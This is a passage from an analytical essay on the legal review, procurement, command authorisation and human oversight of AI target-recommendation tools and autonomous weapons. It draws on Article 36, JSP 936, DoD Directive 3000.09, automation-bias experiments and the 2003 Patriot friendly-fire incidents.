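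A decision-support tool may fall outside the article. Sari and Evans consider a hypothetical system that recommends strikes to a commander. They don't count it as a weapon, because it isn't designed to inflict physical harm directly, or as a means of attack, because the weapons can operate without it. They don't count it as a method of attack either, because a method is a way of using weapons, such as aerial bombardment, and advice to a commander doesn't determine how a bomb reaches its target. They think the answer would probably change if the software nominated targets and other systems attacked them with no human decision in between.

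By this reasoning, the launcher tool escapes mandatory review because an operator accepts or rejects each box. This seems too lenient, because accepting a box counts as a human decision even when the operator has twenty seconds for each one and accepts nearly all of them. Two armies could strike much the same vehicles for much the same reasons, and only one would have to conduct a review. Sari and Evans call the line between supporting human judgement and replacing it "at best fluid". A ministry can choose to review any software that helps to choose targets without settling whether the article covers advisory software. The lawyers will have to answer most of the same questions eventually, because the law on attacks applies to the people who use such software.

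Frequent updates cause another difficulty, because the protocol doesn't define "new". If the vendor retrains the launcher tool every month, it is unclear which version, if any, needs a fresh review. Allenhöfer suggests in the Lieber Institute's article that states repeat the review when a system changes beyond a certain threshold, but doesn't specify the threshold. An army could write its own list of triggers into the contract:

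- the vendor adds a new type of target;
- the army wants to use the tool in a new region or kind of terrain;
- errors exceed an agreed limit in any condition;
- somebody removes or shortens the operator's check.

The last trigger is easy to overlook because the software may not change. If headquarters cuts the time allowed for each box from two minutes to ten seconds, the model is the same, but the way it is used is no longer what the reviewers approved.

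Ministries can leave companies unsure what the law requires, as Britain's has. Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics in the relevant part of JSP 936 but only three on law. In the same document, the ministry expects companies to get their own legal advice. That is reasonable for patents or employment law, but a start-up can't decide how Britain interprets its obligations in war, and many small firms have no lawyers. The military lawyers who conduct Article 36 reviews would be natural people to ask, but they have no mandate to deal with industry in general, including the newcomers who most need their help. Sari and Evans want the ministry to give these lawyers that job and enough staff to do it.

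### Britain, the United States and Ukraine

JSP 936 makes named people responsible. Each major organisation in British defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Its board must also send a yearly statement, with auditable evidence, to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. Projects with the highest ethical risk go to that civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers, while the army and other services can approve their own low-risk projects. The directive explicitly covers software that recognises objects in surveillance video, so it would apply to the launcher tool.

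A weakness of the approval process is that the Ministry of Defence bases the level of approval on the risk that would remain if all the safeguards worked as intended. Suppose the launcher tool shows operators ten harmless vehicles a day, which they are supposed to reject. A project team that assumes they will do so can rate the remaining risk as moderate and avoid scrutiny by senior officials, even though one of the main things those officials should ask is whether operators really catch such errors. It would be safer to base the level of approval on the risk without the safeguards, or at least to require evidence that the safeguards work before counting them.

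The Responsible AI Senior Officers also do less than their title might suggest. By October 2025, 17 organisations had one, from the Royal Navy to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The Ministry of Defence describes their role as "strategic and facilitative" and explains that they don't develop, test or certify systems. When they sign, they vouch for a process, so the army still needs a tester to vouch for the tool. The ministry described its progress as "at a formative stage", and its organisations named the shortage of qualified people as their biggest problem. A cover note to JSP 936 calls it in many ways an "ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools didn't exist yet. Teams that can't meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply later. This approach is honest, but a rushed project could stay at the planning stage for a long time.

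British officials want to move fast on military AI. A procurement model introduced in 2024 allows at most five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones, and favours fielding a basic version quickly and then improving it. Goussac and Boulanin found that the model doesn't explain how the Ministry of Defence's commitments on responsible AI fit into the process. In the ministry's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (June 2026), the Defence Secretary and other leaders urged staff to exploit AI faster than Britain's adversaries.

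The United States wrote its rules earlier. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted the five principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The 2022 pathway called for a toolkit to help buyers apply them, with criteria for evaluating products, guidance for industry and the standard contract language. Under a 2023 directive, autonomous weapons must undergo rigorous, realistic testing, and senior officials must approve them before formal development and again before fielding.

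Pressure for speed grew at the same time. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Replicator used a type of agreement that bypasses the usual federal purchasing regulations. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Officials said that Replicator followed the existing rules on ethics and testing, but Goussac and Boulanin found no public explanation of how the rules work on such short schedules. The department may also lack the people to make the rules work, given the cuts to its testing office and GAO's finding in October 2026 that the department still needed to define roles in its responsible-AI forum.

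Ukraine buys under much greater pressure. It needs cheap drones to make up for shortages of tanks and artillery, and it uses AI so that a drone can finish part of its attack after Russian jamming cuts the link to its pilot. In April 2023 the government set up Brave1, which brings together soldiers, companies and investors. Units can buy directly from its online market, which offers more than 1,000 products, including autonomous drones, ground robots and surveillance systems. This lets the people who will use a product choose it. If the launcher tool were bought this way, there would be almost no distance between the officer who states the need and the operator who looks at the boxes.

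Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review before they reach the market, but few details are public. Ukraine's digital ministry has said it doesn't intend to propose regulation of AI in defence, because it wants innovation to stay fast. In an essay for SIPRI, Goussac warns that leaving purchases to individual units can reduce bureaucracy but may mean that no official who understands AI is there to recognise a supplier's exaggerated claims.

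Units do find out sooner than such officials whether a product works. If a drone keeps missing, its crew will stop buying it and tell other crews. But crews notice misses much more easily than mistaken targets. A crew will see a launcher escape, but it may never learn that a lorry it destroyed was carrying furniture. A market that relies on crews' experience will therefore put much more pressure on vendors to reduce misses than to protect civilians. If Ukraine can manage only a light central review, that review should concentrate on the harms that crews are least likely to see.

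### When delay costs lives

Traditional procurement is slow. The US Air Force's F-35 fighter began as a concept in the mid-1990s, and the first deliveries came in 2011. Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Both companies would benefit from faster buying, but the war in Ukraine supports their argument, since an enemy can develop countermeasures to a new system within months. If an army spends three years perfecting its launcher tool, the tool may work well only on camouflage the enemy no longer uses.

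Delay can also kill people directly. Suppose a sound version of the tool would prevent two deaths a week by finding launchers before they fire. Another 26 weeks of testing would then cost 52 lives. Suppose too that the tool might have a hidden fault that kills one person a week, and that without the testing nobody would notice it for three years, or 156 weeks. If the testing is certain to find the fault, it saves more lives than it costs only when the probability of a fault is greater than

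52 / 156 ≈ 0.33.

So a half-year delay is worthwhile only if the chance that the tool has such a fault is above one in three. A four-week test that would find the same fault would lead to eight deaths through delay, and is worthwhile if the chance is above about 5%. This is a good reason to run the most revealing tests first and to question every week of delay caused by paperwork.

The sum doesn't account for who dies. The two people a week whom the tool saves are probably on the army's own side, while the victims of a fault may be civilians on the other side, who had no say in the purchase. A ministry will find it easier to count the people saved, and its estimate of their number may come from the vendor.

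Releasing new versions of a tool frequently can make it safer as well as get it into service sooner. Engineers have known since the 1980s that complex software rarely works well if they set all the requirements at the start and build everything in one pass. Operators using a basic version may discover within days that the boxes are too small to read, or that the tool confuses launchers with cement mixers. But the Ministry of Defence warns that when releases are continuous, developers are already writing the next version while testers are still examining an earlier one, and faults can accumulate. Frequent releases work only if someone collects the failures, including those that crews don't notice, and can stop the next release until the developers have dealt with them.

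An army can get much of the benefit of speed by fielding the tool narrowly. It could start in dry country, by day, with two minutes for each box and complete logs, while testers continue to work on snow and darkness. It could extend the tool's use as evidence comes in. This takes discipline, because a unit that has found the tool useful in September will want to keep using it in December. The approval itself should therefore state the limits and name the person who can change them.

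Buyers make most of these decisions in peacetime, but the decisions can still be judged by the morality of war. Article 36 already applies in peacetime, to weapons that may not be used for years, and the moral reason for starting early is similar. A commander can refuse to use a bad tool, but can't use a good one that nobody bought, or learn a tool's error rate in snow if nobody paid to measure it. A state that intends to fight justly therefore has to prepare to do so, which includes testing and buying weapons carefully.

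Officials can't foresee the next war, so they can fairly be excused for not testing a tool in a desert where no one expected to fight. That is a poor excuse for not testing it in snow if their own country gets snow every winter. The duty to prepare can also be a reason to buy. If a more accurate tool would keep an army from firing on the wrong vehicles, officials who leave it in committee for five years have also prepared badly.

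## What does a commander answer for when authorising an AI system?

A commander who authorises an AI system usually had no part in building, testing or buying it, but must answer for the decision to use it, including for making that decision without a reasonable idea of what the system would do. The legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower. It covers crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish.

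### Mission command and its conditions

Armies had to work out how to delegate the use of force long before they had AI. Many use mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide most of how to do it. They explain the "why" in the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, which guides subordinates when their orders don't fit events. It might read: "Destroy the launchers near the river so that the relief convoy can cross at dawn. Keep the bridge usable." If headquarters cancels the convoy, a lieutenant who has read this will see that there is now much less reason to hit a launcher beside a block of flats, and can hold fire and ask whether to go ahead.

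Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War as a case where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. Subordinates who are only allowed to follow the plan can't correct it when it goes wrong.

The US Army's 2019 manual on mission command, ADP 6-0, lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Competence is on the list because a colonel who lets a lieutenant change the plan must believe the lieutenant can judge when to change it. The trust has to be mutual because the lieutenant is taking a risk too. Lieutenants who expect the colonel to blame them for every honest mistake will wait for orders instead of changing the plan themselves.

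An AI system can partly meet the first condition. If testers have measured how well the launcher tool finds launchers, the tool has something like competence at that task. It can't meet the condition of mutual trust, because it has no career to lose and no opinion about whether the colonel will back it up. It also can't accept a risk on anyone's behalf. Whether it could show initiative depends on the system. An attack drone with recognition software will keep looking for launchers after the convoy is cancelled. A language model reading the headquarters' messages might well detect the cancellation, but the colonel would need evidence that it did so reliably. The model still couldn't answer for the decision.

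The people around the system can meet all of these conditions. The lieutenant who supervises the drone can understand the purpose, admit uncertainty and call off the attack. So a colonel who wants to apply mission command to AI should delegate to the lieutenant and treat the drone as part of the lieutenant's equipment. This works only if the lieutenant has the time, the information and a working radio link.

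### Does the commander mean to respect the law?

The term "commander's intent" refers to a statement, which may not match what the commander intends. An officer could write "minimise harm to civilians" while hoping to frighten everyone out of the town. Subordinates, lawyers and allies can't observe the officer's intentions directly, but they have some evidence of them.

They can compare the commander's orders with the arrangements for carrying them out. An order to positively identify every target means little if the same commander allows ten seconds per target. They can also ask who requested any loosening of the rules of engagement (a military's own instructions on when its forces may use force) and why.

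A commander's tolerance for civilian harm is hard to judge from the rules alone, because AI can change it without anyone changing a rule. Suppose a commander lets duty officers approve any strike expected to kill no more than two civilians. At 10 strikes a day, they can accept up to 20 expected deaths a day without asking anyone more senior. If the launcher tool then supplies enough targets for 100 strikes a day, they can accept up to 200. A commander who means to protect civilians would notice this and lower the limit or cap the daily total. If the commander leaves the rule alone, somebody should ask why, though the reason may just be carelessness.

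An opinion piece on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander with ninety seconds to authorise a strike. The AI model, supplied by an ally, gives a score of 0.94, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander has to ask over the radio whether they are working to the ally's standard or Australia's. The piece proposes five questions for the lawyer, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI and what the lawyer would ask with ten more seconds.

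These are good questions, but asking five in thirty seconds leaves six seconds for each, so the lawyer can only confirm what people worked out earlier. A commander who settled whose rules applied the afternoon before has shown more respect for legal advice than one who only keeps a lawyer on the radio. The Cove also reminds officers that they can say no, but whether they believe it will depend on what happened to the last officer who did. If a headquarters has approved 500 strikes without one recorded objection, either every strike was clear or people have learned not to object.

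A cynical commander could fake most of this by keeping thorough records. It is harder to fake calling off a strike over a junior lawyer's doubts when headquarters badly wanted it to go ahead, so a few cases like that should count for more than a long policy document.

### A desert tool in a city

Besides good faith, a commander authorising a tool needs to know its task, where and for how long it will run, the conditions testers have tried it in, its known failures, how its operators have been trained and how to stop it. Suppose an army has used the launcher tool in the desert, and a brigade fighting in a city now asks for it.

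| What the commander must know | In the desert | In the city |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mark possible launchers for analysts to check | The brigade wants boxes sent straight to the artillery |
| Place and duration | 400 square kilometres of open ground, two weeks | 30 square kilometres of streets, "until further notice" |
| Tested conditions | 3,000 harmless vehicles, none wrongly marked | No tests |
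| Known failures | Misses launchers under netting | Nobody has tried it on buses, cranes or rubble |
| Operators' training | Ten days on desert video | The same ten days |
| How to stop it | Close the feed, and the boxes disappear | The artillery may keep boxes it has already received |

The task has changed as well as the place. An analyst checks each box in the desert, but nobody would in the city, so the brigade is asking for a different system, even though the software is the same. The last row is easy to miss, but switching off the tool doesn't recall boxes it has already sent to someone else's computer.

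The brigade might reply that the tool has been excellent. But even if it were exactly as accurate in the city, its boxes would be much less reliable. Say the desert drones film 2,000 vehicles a day, of which 20 are launchers. The tool finds 90% of launchers and wrongly marks 0.1% of other vehicles, so it draws 18 correct boxes and about 2 wrong ones. In the city, the drones film 50,000 vehicles a day, of which 5 are launchers. The tool finds 4 or 5 of them and wrongly marks about 50 other vehicles. The share of correct boxes falls from 90% to

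4.5 / (4.5 + 50) ≈ 0.08,

or about one in twelve, although the model hasn't got any worse. And it probably has got worse, because the score still measures only resemblance to the training images. A model that is 95% confident it sees an enemy truck, Devitt points out, may be looking at cardboard wheels that the enemy set up to fool it, or taking every vehicle in fog for a truck.

Before the commander decides whether to authorise the tool, the army could run it on live video of the city without letting anyone act on the boxes. There is plenty of footage, but checking it is slow. If an analyst needs 30 seconds per vehicle, checking 3,000 harmless vehicles takes 25 hours, or five hours for five analysts. If the tool raised no false alarms, that would support a false-alarm rate below about 0.1% in those streets and that weather, though not at night or after an update. The trial would show little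 about missed launchers, since a sample that size might contain none.

After a clean trial, the commander could authorise the tool for 48 hours, by day, in one district, with an analyst and a second source of intelligence for every box. The authorisation should include a condition for stopping. At an error rate of 0.1%, and with traffic spread evenly over the day, the tool should draw about two wrong boxes an hour. Ten in an hour would almost never happen by chance, so if that happens the operator should switch the tool off without asking permission and tell the artillery to delete what it has received from it.

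### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American commanders and weapon designers also work under Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The latest version that appears to be public, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Garamone's summary in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), they must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

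The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, discussing the 2012 version, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The 2023 revision added no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023), but its new flowchart and working group turned a vague review into a procedure officials could follow.

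Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit such waivers and make the reviews transparent, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, and its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still describes the department as largely unforthcoming.

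A commander shouldn't treat senior officials' approval of a weapon as permission for a particular attack. The officials approve it for a kind of use, perhaps years beforehand, and can't know who will be nearby when someone launches it.

The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or mines, and it doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. It also exempts some of the systems it covers from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship with people on it by shooting down incoming missiles.

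The launcher tool is hard to classify here, as it is under Article 36, because it only recommends targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says it is unclear where AI that plans operations and proposes actions would fit. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would settle this by treating the software used from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. That seems right for tools that feed target lists, because having an operator who accepts nearly every recommendation shouldn't exempt them from both reviews.

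A weapon's category can also change during a mission. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones hunt for them one by one, it is doubtful whether a human selected those targets, and unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful attack. A commander can avoid this problem by stating in the order that the authorisation lapses if the formation breaks up, provided testers have shown that the drones can recognise when this happens.

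### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to what commanders must do.

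The memorandum also holds commanders "responsible and accountable", but the passage is about censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. It doesn't say what a commander must know before sending an autonomous weapon into a city.

A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June is more detailed. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require ways to intervene in or terminate a system's operation, manual control as a fail-safe, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A commander considering the city request would benefit most from the database, because another unit may already have seen the tool mark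 buses as launchers. However, the draft leaves much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose funding the administration's latest budget request would cut by two-thirds.

### Appropriate judgement or meaningful control?

Many governments want a stricter standard than "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Cove reports that 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025.

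Neither phrase has an agreed definition. The United States said in 2016 that it had deliberately kept its own phrase vague because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew can't deliberate over each incoming missile. But the vagueness also makes the rule hard to break. A commander who thought about a launch for thirty seconds could claim to have used the appropriate level of judgement.

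"Meaningful human control" is vague too, though its supporters have done more to specify what it could include. In a passage McFarland quotes, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons listed possible requirements in 2021. They include limits on where, how long and how far a weapon may travel, along with predictability, training and a human's ability to deactivate it. The chair added that control needn't be direct or manual.

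On that reading, the two standards overlap a lot and differ mainly once the commander can no longer intervene. Suppose one drone searches 2 square kilometres for ten minutes and another searches 100 square kilometres for six hours. Area multiplied by time is 1,800 times as large for the second drone. If civilians are equally common in both areas, it has very roughly 1,800 times as many chances to meet one in a situation the commander didn't foresee. The commander could claim to have used careful judgement in both launches, but it would be much harder to claim that anyone controls the second drone in its fifth hour.

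Control therefore seems the better standard for the commander's decision, as long as people measure it by such limits and don't take it to require manual operation. Judgement is still necessary, because someone has to choose the limits.

### Where control stops and trust begins

Even a tightly limited drone does things within its limits that nobody controls. McFarland finds existing law "virtually silent" on how humans must relate to the weapons they operate, and turns to research on how organisations govern people. Some researchers treat trust and control as substitutes, so that a manager who trusts an employee more can supervise them less. Others hold that each can reinforce the other, as when clear rules help colleagues trust one another.

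McFarland tentatively suggests a way to combine them. The law would limit what an AI system may do without prescribing how it stays within those limits, and designers would make sure that operators never have to trust it (strictly speaking, rely on it) beyond them. For example, if an order confines a drone to one valley, the drone can choose its own route through the valley, and the operator can rely on it to do so.

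This works for limits that engineers can build in and testers can check, such as an area, a time or a number of shots. Other legal duties can't be set as limits of this kind, such as the duty not to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. If a commander leaves the drone to judge whether harm would be excessive, the commander has to trust it beyond the limit that McFarland wants designers to respect. The commander therefore has to make that judgement beforehand, for an area small enough and a period short enough that it will probably still hold when the drone fires. McFarland accepts that legal limits would need wording that suits this relationship, which would affect weapons reviews and accountability.

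### Advance control directives

Devitt's proposal for advance control directives centres on making the assessment beforehand. A commander would decide what an autonomous system may do while it is out of contact, or acting too fast or too slowly for a person to follow, and would accept responsibility for the result. Devitt models these directives on advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

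The commander would write the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and experienced operators. Together they would work through scenarios, slowing down fast systems such as cyber defences and speeding up slow ones such as undersea surveillance craft. The directive would describe the system, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also state what the manufacturer and the commander each answer for, and which records the system must keep. The commander who signs it needs to know the system thoroughly, while more senior officers need a good summary.

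Devitt argues that a justified autonomous weapon ought to have such a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified. The less controversial examples include robots that search collapsed mines. Commanders would also answer for what they told a system not to do. For example, somebody should decide in advance whether an uncrewed vessel that passes a stranded boat should stop to help, even though stopping would give away the vessel's position.

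The most obvious difficulty is that people plan badly for events they haven't lived through. Devitt acknowledges this and cites extensive evidence that medical directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change in ways the earlier conversations didn't cover. War is hardly more predictable. If twenty yes-or-no facts could matter to an attack, such as whether it is raining or whether anyone has surrendered, there are just over a million (2²⁰) possible combinations. A team that spent one minute on each would need about two years of continuous work.

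Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, won't change its mind, and that commanders can limit it to functions they can plan for. But a patient's directive normally goes to a relative or a doctor, who can see when the case isn't the one the patient had in mind. A drone out of radio contact has nobody to notice this. The commander also accepts a risk to civilians who never saw the document, whereas the patient accepts one to their own body.

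A default rule of not attacking when events don't match the directive helps only if the drone can detect the mismatch. A tool that gives a timber lorry a target score of 0.93 has failed to detect it. The safest defaults use things that a machine can measure without recognising anything, such as the time, the fuel left, the number of shots fired and, unless jamming makes it uncertain, its position. "Return after twenty minutes" covers the unexpected better than another fifty scenarios would. Stopping by default also carries risk, since a missile defence system that stops in a confusing situation may let a missile through.

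A commander may also be pressured or misled into authorising a system. Suppose a general wants the directive for the city signed by six o'clock, and the staff leave the missing tests out of the briefing. Devitt holds that commanders aren't morally responsible for a decision if someone coerced them into it or gave them only part of the information to suit an agenda. This is fair to the commander, but on its own it would let a general get an attack authorised by bullying or misleading a subordinate, who then couldn't be blamed. Responsibility has to pass to whoever applied the pressure or withheld the facts. Devitt partly addresses this by suggesting that the higher commander should understand every directive below and accept ultimate responsibility for the system's use.

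The test should be whether the commander could have refused and kept the job, rather than whether the commander felt free, because every order in an army carries some pressure. The form should make refusing easy to record. The commander in the city could write "No tests in streets. Ask again after 3,000 vehicles", with the time and a signature. A general who still wanted the tool that evening would then have to sign underneath.

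## When can an operator be relied on to catch the machine's errors?

Testers, buyers and commanders often accept a tool with known faults because they expect an operator to reject its mistakes. If the launcher tool draws a box around a timber lorry, they assume the operator will look at the picture and see a timber lorry. An army can test whether operators actually do this, much as it tests software.

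Operators can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias can lead an operator to approve a lorry that the tool has marked as a launcher, even when the picture clearly shows a lorry, or to miss a launcher in plain view because the tool did not mark it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. An operator who has seen the tool wrongly mark three lorries in an hour may dismiss the launcher it marks next.

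### What the experiments found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was correct.

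People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after advice from the AI. The rate was 25% for people with moderate knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people defer to it more than they would with none, which is a concern for any army that plans to give its operators a one-day course.

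These figures count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the 16% may include people who ignored good advice. Participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, which gave them good reason to listen to an adviser. Trained operators should be much better at their task, so the rates probably don't apply to them, even if the pattern does.

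The closest evidence on trained operators comes from the US Military Academy at West Point. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets the same test in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier trials, where the picture contained enough information to find the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. The AI's advice was wrong in only about half of all these easier trials. In that half, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed the AI 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

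Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but the advice was equally random under both descriptions. A soldier who pays attention to testing is therefore also easier to mislead with false claims about it.

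Cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively. The researchers counted anyone who didn't switch answers as rejecting the advice, and they acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The results are therefore weak evidence about algorithm aversion, even though, taken literally, they would mean that people refused about nine in ten good recommendations.

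The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is encouraging, but it is based on 20 mistakes in a survey that took about 12 minutes. The cadets were students, and nobody was tired or under fire. The civilians they were compared with took the test in 2022, when fewer people had used AI. West Point also selects its students, so the study can't show that training made the difference. It also couldn't measure how often people miss something because the machine didn't point it out.

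A more accurate tool may not help operators stay alert, because checking its output feels like a waste of time after it has been right 500 times. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference in a task where people had almost nothing to check the machine's advice against. Participants saw eight images in sequence, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol marking it as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a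 missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it could be wrong.

In two experiments, one in a laboratory with 135 participants and one online with 423, a robot agreed or disagreed with people's answers at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answers in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Accuracy fell from 72.1% for first answers to 53.8% after the robot disagreed in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answers became about 16 percentage points more confident.

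Holbrook and colleagues stress that they didn't design the task to model real military targeting. A real operator can usually look at the video again, while these participants had to rely on memory. The results are therefore most relevant to operators who can't look again, for example because the video has frozen or the screen shows a score without a usable picture.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

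No experiment can reproduce weeks at a console during a war. The Patriot shootdowns provide some evidence of what happens in those conditions, because investigators closely examined how the crews came to fire on the two friendly aircraft.

The crews had good reason to trust Patriot. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles killed coalition troops.

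On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which would have threatened the battery itself. The British inquiry found that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules, according to a statement to Parliament by the junior defence minister, Caplin (2004). The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, had also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the IFF appeared to the Tornado's crew to be working normally, and that the battery was operating on its own because of the state of its communications equipment. The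 Patriot crew therefore had very little time and few people to consult about the hostile classification, and no friendly reply to contradict it.

Commanders wanted a second look before any more launches, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains how this safeguard failed. The system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker but found and hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had hit.

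The officer was in the loop by almost any definition, and no launcher would have fired without that order. But the officer either didn't know or didn't remember what the order would do.

Training had made such mistakes more likely. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 there were nine missiles among 41,000 coalition flights. If the system had mistaken one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones. Hawley adds that the Army taught crews "rote drills" and put them on duty once they could perform them. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had also cut training and used less experienced crews.

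The panel also blamed the IFF system's poor performance and the weak links between Patriot and other air-defence units. It wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, and software, displays and training that would give operators more control. The Army had known about the identification problem. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing that recommended manual operation and cited earlier exercises in which crews had positively identified too few aircraft.

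Hawley had warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper. Engineers had adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit. Because Hawley had predicted an accident, he had an interest in showing that it was predictable, but the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about trust and training. By 2017 the Army was teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications. Hawley thought the training was still too short, and similar errors still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

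### The Navy's habit of doubt

Like the Army's Patriot, the US Navy's Aegis system can identify, track and fire at incoming threats without human input, but the Navy has taught its crews to use it differently. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each radar contact, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. In a 1991 manual, the Navy warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get other aircraft to look at a doubtful contact.

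This practice gives crews more chances to notice a mistake, but not when they are in a hurry. Under the same manual, sailors who were short of time and had received no correct IFF reply had to assume that the contact was an enemy. A crew that followed this rule might have fired at the Tornado too.

Human involvement didn't prevent a much deadlier error in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian vessels, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion. That may be too simple, because the crew seem not to have taken in the information, rather than to have read it and disbelieved it. Teaching sailors to trust Aegis more wouldn't help someone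 who misreads the altitude.

The disasters show that having a person approve the launch is poor protection in either service if that person is rushed or misunderstands the display. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. There are too few disasters to show which service has the safer approach, especially as ships and land batteries face different threats.

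### Reviewing 288 flags

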